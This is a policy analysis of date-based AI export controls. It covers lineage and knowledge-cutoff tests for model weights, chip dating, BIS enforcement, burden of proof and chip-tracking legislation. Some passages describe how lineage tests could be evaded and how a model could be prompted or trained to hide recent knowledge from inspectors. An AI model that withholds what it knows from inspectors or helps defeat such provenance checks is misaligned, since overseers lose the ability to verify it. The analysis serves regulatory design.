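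A quantized copy can usually be matched to its original. A 4-bit copy of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding the weights can hide a small amount of further training. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that a light fine-tune and a 4-bit copy can have similar scores. In one case, the weights of a fine-tuned Llama 2 had changed so little that the tool classified the model as a compressed copy.

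Someone could exploit this by fine-tuning a 2024 model in 2026, quantizing it and selling it as a compressed copy of the original. The lineage test would correctly trace it to the 2024 parent. To detect the later training, the inspector would need to reproduce the conversion or notice a change in the model's behaviour, such as answering dangerous questions that the original refused.

A more determined person might try to remove all traces of a model's lineage. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to evade REEF made it unusable, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that removing half of a model's weights made it harder to identify but also badly damaged it. These results suggest that crude evasion damages the model, but they do not show that every method would. Bin Adil and Aamir point to published attacks that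 defeat fingerprints researchers had thought robust.

### Comparing answers

An inspector may only be able to send questions to a closed model and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The inspector gives a suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often the two models choose the same next token. The inspector also compares the suspect with unrelated control models, because any two language models will sometimes agree.

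Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30 percent. The gap is about eight standard errors, too large to be chance. With only 100 prompts, the same gap would be about 1.5 standard errors and could plausibly be chance. The test repeats this comparison for every control, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons, and the suspect must agree with the possible parent significantly more than with each control.

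Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it named were right, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships. With more prompts, it found more relationships but also made more mistakes, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. Accuracy also depended on the choice of controls, and with only four random controls, fewer than 10 percent of the matches were right on the more varied of the two benchmarks.

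Accuracy would also depend on what share of the inspected models were derived. A test might catch 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. If half the inspected models were derived, about 94 percent of the models it flagged would be derived. If only one in 20 were, that figure would drop to 47 percent. An inspector could reasonably use such a result to demand the weights or training records, but it would be weak evidence for a penalty.

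The test also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. A company could alter some of its model's answers to reduce agreement with the parent. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test for models that return only text, and similarly assumes that neither the model nor its interface detects the inspector's questions and changes the answers.

### What a model knows about recent events

A model's knowledge of events gives more direct evidence of its age. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little or no information from its training. Developers often publish this date, but it can be misleading. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predicted text from different periods and found that the effective cutoff often differed from the stated one, partly because recent collections of web pages contain much old material.

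That method needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, which are unavailable for many closed models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human judges. The paper then used a statistical method to find dates at which the average score changed sharply.

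| Model | Released | Stated knowledge cutoff | Sharp falls in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Summer 2025 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Summer 2025 | Mid-2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | March 2025 | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | March 2025 | August 2024 | January 2024 |

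Some models' recall drops at two dates, perhaps because their developers used less data about the later period or added it in a separate stage of training. The two Gemma models were released together, but the smaller one appears to be four months older, probably because it retained less from training. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost four years before its release.

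A model can also come out more than a year after its knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues found a likely knowledge cutoff of October 2023 for both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which Meta released in July and December 2024. *Re-Search* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model whose developer does not report a knowledge cutoff. An outside audit put the cutoff at December 2024. If a rule exempted models released before January 1, 2025, this model's knowledge alone would not rule out a release just before that date.

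Knowledge of events after the cutoff date is much better evidence, because it shows that a version is too new. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge cutoff can't be later than its release date unless the developer changes the weights afterwards. The inspector has to cut off internet access and rule out hidden instructions that contain recent facts, since either could make an old model look new.

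A company might try to hide this knowledge by telling the model to answer as if it were still 2024. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that such instructions are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to ignore later events, answered a forecasting question about NATO by recalling when countries had ratified a decision. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also found frequent failures, although better instructions reduced them. Later knowledge can also affect a forecast without appearing in the model's explanation, so the inspector should check whether its forecasts are suspiciously accurate.

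Training a model to refuse would be more effective. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of the questions about events after December 2024, and an inspector could not tell from a refusal alone whether the model lacked the information or was withholding it. Multiple-choice questions may help, because *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that models could pick out correct figures even when their claims about what they knew were unreliable. A developer could also leave recent material out of the training data, so that the model would have no later knowledge to reveal.

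The tests also give different cutoffs for the same models. *HindsightBench* (2026) measured knowledge cutoffs by asking models to recall the outcomes of dated decisions, and its dates for Anthropic's models were earlier than even the more cautious of the two dates the company publishes. An inspector should therefore rely on a model's clear knowledge of particular events rather than on an estimated cutoff, which could be months off.

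### Disputes over a model's origin

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of the two models and compared the curves. The curves had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir.

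Reuters reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. The group's analysis later disappeared from the internet, and no neutral body settled the question.

The correlation justified investigating but was weak proof. It compares only one number per layer, and models with similar designs and training methods can have similar curves. Matching thousands of individual units would have been more convincing, and Huawei had published the weights needed to do it. Even if HonestAGI was right, Pangu was still a 2025 model, derived from a 2024 model.

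An earlier dispute ended more clearly. In May 2024 three students in the United States released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a Chinese team had published shortly before. The Chinese team had trained its model on unpublished scans of ancient characters on bamboo slips. It then showed that Llama3-V could also read these characters and made the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised, and Llama3-V was withdrawn.

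The shared ability was better evidence than a similarity score because the students had no other plausible way to acquire it. A developer could prepare such evidence by teaching a model a few secret facts before release. This would help identify copies, but a model trained on the original's answers might also pick up the facts.

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A user found an identifier in Cursor's software that pointed to Kimi. TechCrunch reported that Cursor then confirmed the connection and that a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under an authorized commercial arrangement.

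Cursor says that only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi. If so, the further training used about three times as much computing as the base, far above the one-third at which the European Commission suggests treating a modified model as new. A lineage test might link Composer 2 to Kimi, but it would not measure the amount of further training.

### Why lineage does not establish a date

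Descent from a dated model establishes only the earliest date a model could have been made. A model derived from the published version of Llama 2 must be later than that version's release in July 2023, but it could have been made at any time since. In the Mistral leak, the independence test confirms the link to Llama 2, but the September 2023 date comes from Mensch. The test would produce the same match for a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 in December 2026.

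The parent's date can also expose a false claim. Suppose a seller says that a model dates from 2024, but a test shows that it is related to one first released in 2026. The seller might have copied the 2026 model, or that model's developer might have started from the seller's. The test does not show which came first, but an earlier timestamped hash from either party would help settle it. A merge is easier to interpret if the inspector can identify its parents, because it can't be older than its newest parent.

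The table shows what an inspector could conclude about a model that someone claims to have released before a cutoff date of January 1, 2025.

| Finding | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| It descends from a model released in 2023 | The claim may be true or false |
| It is a merge with a parent first trained in 2026 | The claim is false |
| It is related to a 2026 model, direction unknown | The claim is doubtful, but either could be the parent |
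| It knows unpredictable events from March 2026 without outside help | This version is too new |
| It knows nothing after October 2023 | The claim may be true or false |
| It matches no known model | The test gives no date |

Distillation causes the most serious error because it can add new abilities to old weights. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and several smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of the smaller models started from a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 mathematics model that Alibaba had released in September 2024. In DeepSeek's tests, the distilled version solved 55.5 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

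A weight-based test would connect that distilled model to Qwen2.5 but not to R1. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists a distilled Qwen model with the pruned and quantized relatives of Qwen2.5-7B. The match is correct because the distilled model started from those weights. But with a cutoff of January 1, 2025, an inspector who dated the model by this match would exempt a model that DeepSeek made after the cutoff with the help of a more capable one.

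Tests that compare activations or answers might detect the teacher's influence, but the evidence so far is weak. Zhang and colleagues applied REEF to FuseLLM-7B, which started from Llama 2 and also learned from the outputs of two other models. It scored 0.9996 against Llama 2, and 0.67 and 0.62 against the other two. Zhang and colleagues counted all three as successful identifications. But in later tests by Tang and colleagues, unrelated models averaged 0.73, so two models with no connection could easily score 0.67 or 0.62.

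## Who checks, and who must prove the date

Several people handle an AI chip's paperwork between the seller's warehouse and the buyer's data centre, and some of them see the chip itself, but American rules do not require any of them to find out when it was made. A government that adopted a cutoff date would have to require someone to check, and decide what happens to chips whose production date nobody can prove.

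### One shipment from sale to investigation

Suppose BIS exempted every H100 packaged before January 1, 2024 from the licence requirement. An American dealer then sells 64 used H100s to a data centre in Malaysia, where advanced chips have needed a licence since November 2026.

The dealer classifies the goods first. The datasheet shows that 3A090 covers the H100, so the dealer has to decide whether these 64 chips are old enough for the exemption. The dealer wants the sale, and nobody else has to consider the chips' age before export. The dealer then files the export electronically and enters a code for the exemption. Because the filing has no field for a manufacture date, that code would be the government's only record of the claim.

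Customs officers can stop a shipment, usually after a tip or a screening program flags it. If they open a box, they can confirm that it holds H100s, but to learn the chips' age they would have to copy the serial numbers and ask Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods of every kind in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

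Licensing officers would never see this sale, because exempt goods need no application. If the date only affected how BIS reviewed applications, an officer could ask for proof before the chips left. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, averaging 62 days each. It does not ask for production dates now, even for very large orders. By May 11, 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

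After delivery, a BIS officer may visit the data centre to count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the export papers. This can show that the chips are still there, but the officer would need Nvidia's records to tell when they were made. The labels might also have come from other machines, as they allegedly did on the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

If something looks wrong, BIS agents can demand documents from the dealer, the previous owner and Nvidia. No one would be likely to learn when the chips were packaged until this stage, so BIS would need the manufacturer's help in almost every case about a date. That can be awkward when the suspect is one of the manufacturer's customers. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought heavily from Nvidia. The case went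 to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, 2026.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, across all the products it controls. It made 54 of them before deciding on a licence and 1,786 after shipment. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent.

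Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials overseas. At that staffing level, each official abroad would make about 65 checks a year. Kessler called these resources "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions, 65 of them abroad. The shortage has been worst where chip smuggling is common. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reported that a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, although that may have changed.

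If BIS devoted a tenth of its post-shipment checks to the age of chips, it would make about 180 such visits a year worldwide. At each site, an officer can read the serial numbers of 64 GPUs through management software in minutes, and Nvidia could look them up the same day. The number of visits limits these checks more than the time each one takes, so BIS would gain more from checking dates before export, when exporters have to send it the evidence.

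### What a false date could cost

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026, testimony by the official in charge of export enforcement; Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2025). The government normally raises the dollar amount for inflation every January, but *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, cancelled that year's increase.

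The fixed sum applies to sales below about $187,000. A dealer who illegally exported one used H100, at an assumed price of $20,000, could owe almost 19 times its value. If the dealer exported all 64, worth $1.28 million, and BIS treated the sale as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.56 million.

Peters told Congress that these penalties are too low to deter violators, and a rough calculation supports this for large sales. Suppose a false date adds $5,000 to the price of a $30,000 chip. The maximum penalty is $60,000 per chip, so a dealer who cares only about money profits on average if the chance of paying it is below one in 12. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum, as in February 2026, when Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million.

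Prison is a stronger threat. A person who wilfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. But prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult if the dealer can plausibly say the chips looked old.

The government generally has five years from a violation to bring a case. Peters has asked Congress to extend this to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

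### If nobody can prove the date

The evidence of age will be incomplete for many used chips, so the rule must assign the burden of proof. That choice largely determines what the cutoff achieves.

| Chip | If the exporter must prove it is old | If the government must prove it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Old, with records | Allowed | Allowed |
| Old, without records | Refused | Allowed |
| New, with records | Refused | Refused |
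| New, without records | Refused | Allowed |

Suppose owners want to export 1,000 used chips, of which 600 are old and 400 are new, and officials can judge a chip's age only from the owners' papers. Papers survive for 80 percent of each group. If exporters must prove that a chip is old, 480 old chips can leave, but the other 120 and all the new chips cannot. If the government must prove that a chip is new, all 600 old chips can leave, along with the 80 new chips that have no papers.

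If officials release chips that lack documents proving their date, owners of new chips will discard their papers, and all 1,000 chips could leave. If officials block those chips instead, owners will keep their records, though some will forge documents. Officials can counter forgery by accepting only dates that the manufacturer confirms, but they have no similar remedy for discarded papers unless the manufacturer's records supply the missing dates.

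The 1994 U.S. ban on large-capacity magazines put the burden of proving the date on the government, while the Endangered Species Act puts it on the owner. The Act exempts antiques at least 100 years old from its trade restrictions if nobody has repaired them with material from a protected species since December 28, 1973. A dealer who wants to import an ivory carving as an antique has to show that it qualifies, so a carving whose age the dealer can't prove stays out even if it is 150 years old.

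If a rule does not specify who must prove the production date, the answer may depend on how the rule is worded. In *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), the Supreme Court described a general principle that whoever claims a special exception to a prohibition has to prove it. If a rule requires a licence "for H100s packaged on or after January 1, 2024", the date is part of the violation, so BIS would probably have to prove it. If the rule instead covers all H100s "except those packaged before January 1, 2024", the exporter would probably have to prove the date. BIS could avoid the argument by stating in the rule who has the burden of proof.

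Even then, an exporter who bears the burden of proof might never have to meet it. With a complete exemption, the Malaysian sale goes ahead on the dealer's own judgement, and the dealer has to prove the date only if BIS investigates. To make the burden effective, BIS would need to see the evidence before export, for example by requiring a manufacturer's certificate with the export filing. It already uses a similar approach with fabricators, who must rebut a presumption before they can ship an advanced chip without a licence.

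Requiring exporters to prove a chip's date can hurt some honest owners. A university that bought eight H100s in 2023 and lost the invoice might be unable to sell them abroad. But it could still apply for an ordinary licence, and it would not need the invoice if Nvidia can date the chips from their identifiers. Since a few companies hold good records for most advanced chips, it seems better to put the burden of proof on the exporter.

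### What a reseller without papers "knows"

The EAR define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. BIS advises exporters to investigate red flags, or warning signs, and not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information. Most of the published red flags concern the buyer, such as one who won't explain what the product is for or who gives a freight company's address as the final destination.

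An exporter can be liable without any such knowledge. In a civil case, BIS generally needs to show only that the item required a licence and that the exporter did not have one. If some of the dealer's 64 chips date from 2024, the dealer's honest belief that they were older might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the export. Under General Prohibition Ten, knowledge matters more for later buyers.

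Suppose the dealer bought the chips from a bankrupt cloud company whose files are gone. Missing papers are common in such sales and would not, on their own, show a high probability that the chips are too new. The result changes if someone has scraped off the serial numbers, or if the supplier charges extra for chips "with a 2023 invoice". A dealer who goes ahead without asking why is avoiding the facts, and BIS could treat that as knowledge.

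The hardest case is a dealer who could have checked the chips' production date but did not. The serial numbers are readable, but without a public lookup service, a small dealer can reasonably say it had no way to date the chips. If Nvidia or BIS opened such a service, it would help BIS even if BIS officers never used it, because dealers would largely lose that excuse. A dealer who skipped a free, two-minute check would look as if it were wilfully avoiding the answer, and one who made the check would have actual knowledge of the date.

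### Records older than five years

Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep export records for five years. The period runs from the latest of several events, including the export, any reexport or diversion that the company knows about, and the end of the transaction. If BIS asks for a record that the company still has, the company must keep it longer.

| Export | Earliest date the exporter may normally discard its records |
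|---|---|
| A100 exported in June 2020 | June 2025 |
| H100 exported in March 2023 | March 2028 |
| H200 exported in December 2024 | December 2029 |

Records for the first exported A100s may therefore already have been lawfully discarded. A dealer who reexports one of those chips in 2026 must keep the records of that sale until 2031, but they show only that the chip existed in 2026.

The gap is wider for chips sold within the United States, since the recordkeeping duty covers exports and related transactions. A company that bought H100s in Texas in 2023 and used them there may never have had an export record to keep. The EAR's list of records also does not clearly include a factory's internal production logs, so companies may be free to discard those at any time.

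The time limit for bringing a case makes this worse. Suppose a dealer exports a chip in 2031 and falsely claims that it dates from 2023. BIS would have until 2036 to act, but the original seller could have discarded its records in 2028. If a cutoff date applies indefinitely, companies need to keep records for as long as the chips last. After Congress extended the time limit for sanctions cases to ten years in 2024, the Treasury Department began requiring companies to keep sanctions records for ten years. A similar BIS rule would cover most of an AI chip's useful life, but it would help with dates only if it also covered production records.

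### A register of serial numbers

A register would record each chip's date from the start. When a packager finished a chip, the designer would enter its internal identifier and packaging date, and the board maker would later add a serial number. Cars have a simpler system, in which the tenth character of a modern American vehicle identification number gives the model year.

At 200 bytes per entry, a register of ten million chips would take up only 2 gigabytes. Designers would worry more about secrecy than storage, since a complete register would reveal how many chips they make and when. To protect this information, the register could return only "before the cutoff", "after the cutoff" or "not found".

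A register could also cover older chips if designers uploaded their past records before discarding them. BIS would then need to fill the remaining gaps by a deadline, for instance by inviting owners to register undated chips with whatever proof they have. The register would also expose some copied labels, because the same serial number would appear in two places. It wouldn't help with Huawei's chips, since Huawei has no reason to contribute.

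Fabricators could provide an easier check on the total by adding the number of dies of each design they had finished by the cutoff to the quarterly reports they already send BIS. If the reports totaled 100,000 dies and exporters claimed the exemption for 130,000 single-die chips, at least 30,000 claims would be false. The count would not identify which ones, but BIS would have reason to stop accepting claims without individual proof.

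Employees are another source of evidence, since a worker who swaps labels knows which chips are misdated. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected through their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval. If the government collected the maximum fine of $2.56 million for the 64 H100s, an informant could receive $256,000 to $768,000.

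### What the Chip Security Act would add

Congress may soon require part of this record-keeping for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling by letting the government verify where exported chips are. As introduced in May 2025, it would require exporters to equip chips with location verification within 180 days of enactment, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) in The Korea Times.

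By December 4, 2026, the measure was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, and the president had to sign it.

The most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated June 28. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent to, or transferred within, a foreign country. The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location, a regular inventory at the data centre, or a statement by a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The final version may differ, although Eastland's description of "location tracking or inventory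 monitoring" matches this text.

The June text has no exception for older chips, because the duty depends on when someone exports or transfers a chip. If the requirement is in force by 2028, it would work as follows.

| Chip | Does it need a security mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Made in 2023, exported from the United States in 2028 | Yes |
| Made in 2023, in the same Malaysian data centre since 2024 | No |
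| The same chip, sold to another Malaysian company in 2028 | Yes |
| Made in 2028, used in the United States | No |

This avoids having to establish a chip's age. The inventory option also makes the duty workable for A100s, which cannot generate a signed report of their identity.

For a date rule, the more useful provision lets the Commerce Department keep a record of covered chips, with each one's location and current user. The department may demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making or selling chips for export. The text does not mention production dates, but a record of individual chips needs some way to tell them apart, most likely a serial number, which Nvidia could match to a production date. The department may also verify the location of chips that have already left the country, which could bring some older ones into the record. Pure fabricators such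 as TSMC are exempt from the mechanism requirements, though apparently not from the duty to supply information.

### Objections to tracking chips

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. Supporters point to a method that has worked in a demonstration with H100s, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. The delay sets a maximum distance to the chip, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because that round trip would take at least 26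 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative because a busy network can also cause the delay.

Nvidia has since moved some way towards the supporters' position. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it has not announced penalties for customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that tracking would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

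The software would help least with the chips a cutoff date would exempt. It runs on chips from the H100's generation onward, but cryptographically proves a chip's identity only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An inspector who wanted signed proof from an H200 would have to use Nvidia's separate attestation service.

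The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, in response to an earlier Senate text. It warns that attackers could exploit the mechanism to locate chips in sensitive government systems, or even disable them. The June text partly addresses this by excluding chips in the United States and stating that the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or hardware changes. But the department might still have the power to require these under other laws. Inventories carry much less of this risk because they add no software to the chip, though a stolen list of locations would still be valuable.

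Companies also face compliance costs, and foreign buyers may dislike American monitoring. The June text would let the department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a former official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. If that is right, few buyers would switch to Huawei just to avoid an annual inventory.

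### Weights sent as data

An agency has far fewer chances to inspect a model's weights than physical goods, because a company can send weights over the internet without customs checks or electronic export filings. Encryption would hide the contents from anyone watching the network. Customs officers could search a hard drive that a traveller carries across the border, but few people would need to take that risk.

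Under the EAR, sending software or technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption does not normally count as an export if nobody stores it in certain restricted countries. But giving someone the password or key can require the same permission as giving them the file. If a rule covered model weights, investigators would therefore look for when a foreign customer could first decrypt them.

Investigators might use sales documents as evidence, as a case from October 2026 shows. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). The company had sent USB keys that unlock its software to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary through a distributor, and had kept updates available for download. BIS treated the keys as "access information".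 Documents for the distributor sales named the final customer, so investigators could learn who received the software without intercepting a download.

For weights, the equivalent records would be the contract, the cloud provider's download logs and the history of who held the keys. These could show who received a file and when. To establish the model's age, an agency would also need a timestamped hash from before the cutoff. The exporter is best placed to supply one, so it is reasonable to make the exporter prove the date. BIS could require the hash in a licence application and check it against the exporter's stored copy during an audit.

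If the file has already gone to an uncooperative buyer, BIS may have no way to examine it. The sender could show inspectors the 2024 model it claims to have exported and hide the 2026 model it sent. Download logs that record each file's hash would expose the substitution if an independent cloud company kept them. If the sender ran its own servers, BIS would depend on employees, messages or a copy that later turned up elsewhere.

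## Date lines compared with performance thresholds

A government that regulates a chip's speed doesn't have to prove the chip's age, and a laboratory can measure the speed without any records from the manufacturer. But once BIS publishes a speed limit, a company can design a chip to fall just under it, as Nvidia did within weeks of the first controls.

### How Nvidia fitted chips under the limits

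The October 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had full-speed links but much less computing power. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and, for the H20, figures that SemiAnalysis published in November 2023.

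| Chip | TPP | Links, gigabytes per second | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The lower tier of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20, which has a density of about 2.9, narrowly missed both criteria.

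The slower links of the A800 and H800 were a modest handicap. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so slow links leave some of them waiting, but good software can avoid much of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security learned that chips the 2022 limits allowed could be nearly as good for training as the chips they restricted. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to MeriTalk, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, said in a January 2026 letter that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in getting high performance from the H800.

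The H20 was much worse for training but very good at running finished models. To generate each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than computing speed. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would run large language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, H20s were instrumental in producing DeepSeek's R1 model. But DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it trained R1 on 512 H800s, so the H20's role is uncertain.

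Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the US government took about 11 months to restrict the A800 and more than a year to restrict the H20. Nvidia disclosed that the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 also covered any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Three months later the Trump administration said it would license H20 sales again.

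A release-date rule could have covered these chips from launch, because Nvidia released each of them after BIS published the limits it was designed to stay within. But a rule that restricted only new designs would have exempted the A100, which had been on sale since 2020 and was one of the main targets of the 2022 controls.

### Measures a factory can check

A performance threshold also depends on an honest description of the chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that controls on fabricators would work better with "verifiable technical metrics", such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Companies had asked for more detailed guidance on checking customers' claims, and BIS wanted to give them objective tests.

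Another advantage of transistor counts is that switching off parts of a chip doesn't lower them. Nvidia slowed the A800's links without removing the circuits, so the chip has the same 54 billion or so transistors as the A100. The H20 uses a partly disabled version of the H100's die, which has 80 billion. Both are far above the 30 billion limit. To get under it, a designer has to make a smaller chip.

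The disadvantage of counting transistors is that many chips with no role in AI data centres have just as many. Apple's M2 Max, a laptop processor, has 67 billion. A high count therefore creates only a presumption, and the government still relies on approved designers such as Nvidia to state their chips' performance.

Companies also need to know that the rule applies to them. In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to make clear that the January 2025 rule was still in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

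### Four rules applied to the same four chips

Suppose a government wants to keep chips faster than the H200 out of a country. It could choose one of four rules:

- Production date: allow chips packaged before January 1, 2026.
- Release date: allow designs first sold before January 1, 2026.
- Performance: allow chips with a TPP below 21,000.
- Named products: allow only the A100, H100 and H200.

An exporter has four products. The first is an H200 built in 2026. The second is a weak chip with a TPP of 1,500, first sold in 2027. The third, the "X1", is an H100 packaged in 2024 that goes on sale under its new name in 2027. The fourth, the "Y1", is a 2027 design capable of a TPP of 60,000, which its maker limits to the H200's level with software.

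| Product | Production date | Release date | Performance | Named products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 built in 2026 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak chip from 2027 | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| X1, a renamed H100 | Allowed | Depends on what counts as a new product | Allowed | Refused until someone adds the name |
| Y1, a new chip with a software limit | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

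Blocking exports of the weak chip is a mistake because it loses sales without protecting anything the government cares about. The lost sales could be large. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region that includes China in the three months to October 2026. A date rule would gradually close that market as customers moved to newer products.

Refusing the 2026 H200 is also a trade error if the government cares only about how good each chip is, because the buyer could legally have an identical one from 2024. If the government wants to limit the country's total computing power, however, the other three rules are mistaken, because they would let Nvidia keep making H200s for export indefinitely unless the government also capped the quantity.

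The X1 shows why a release-date rule must define what counts as a new product. If a new name is enough, the rule blocks a chip that is identical to a permitted one, though the seller can avoid this by restoring the old name. If the date is set by the die, a company can keep releasing new versions with an old date. The A800, for example, would have kept the A100's date of 2020. A list of banned products would be worse for security than the list of permitted ones in the table, because a chip sold under a new name would be exempt until officials added it.

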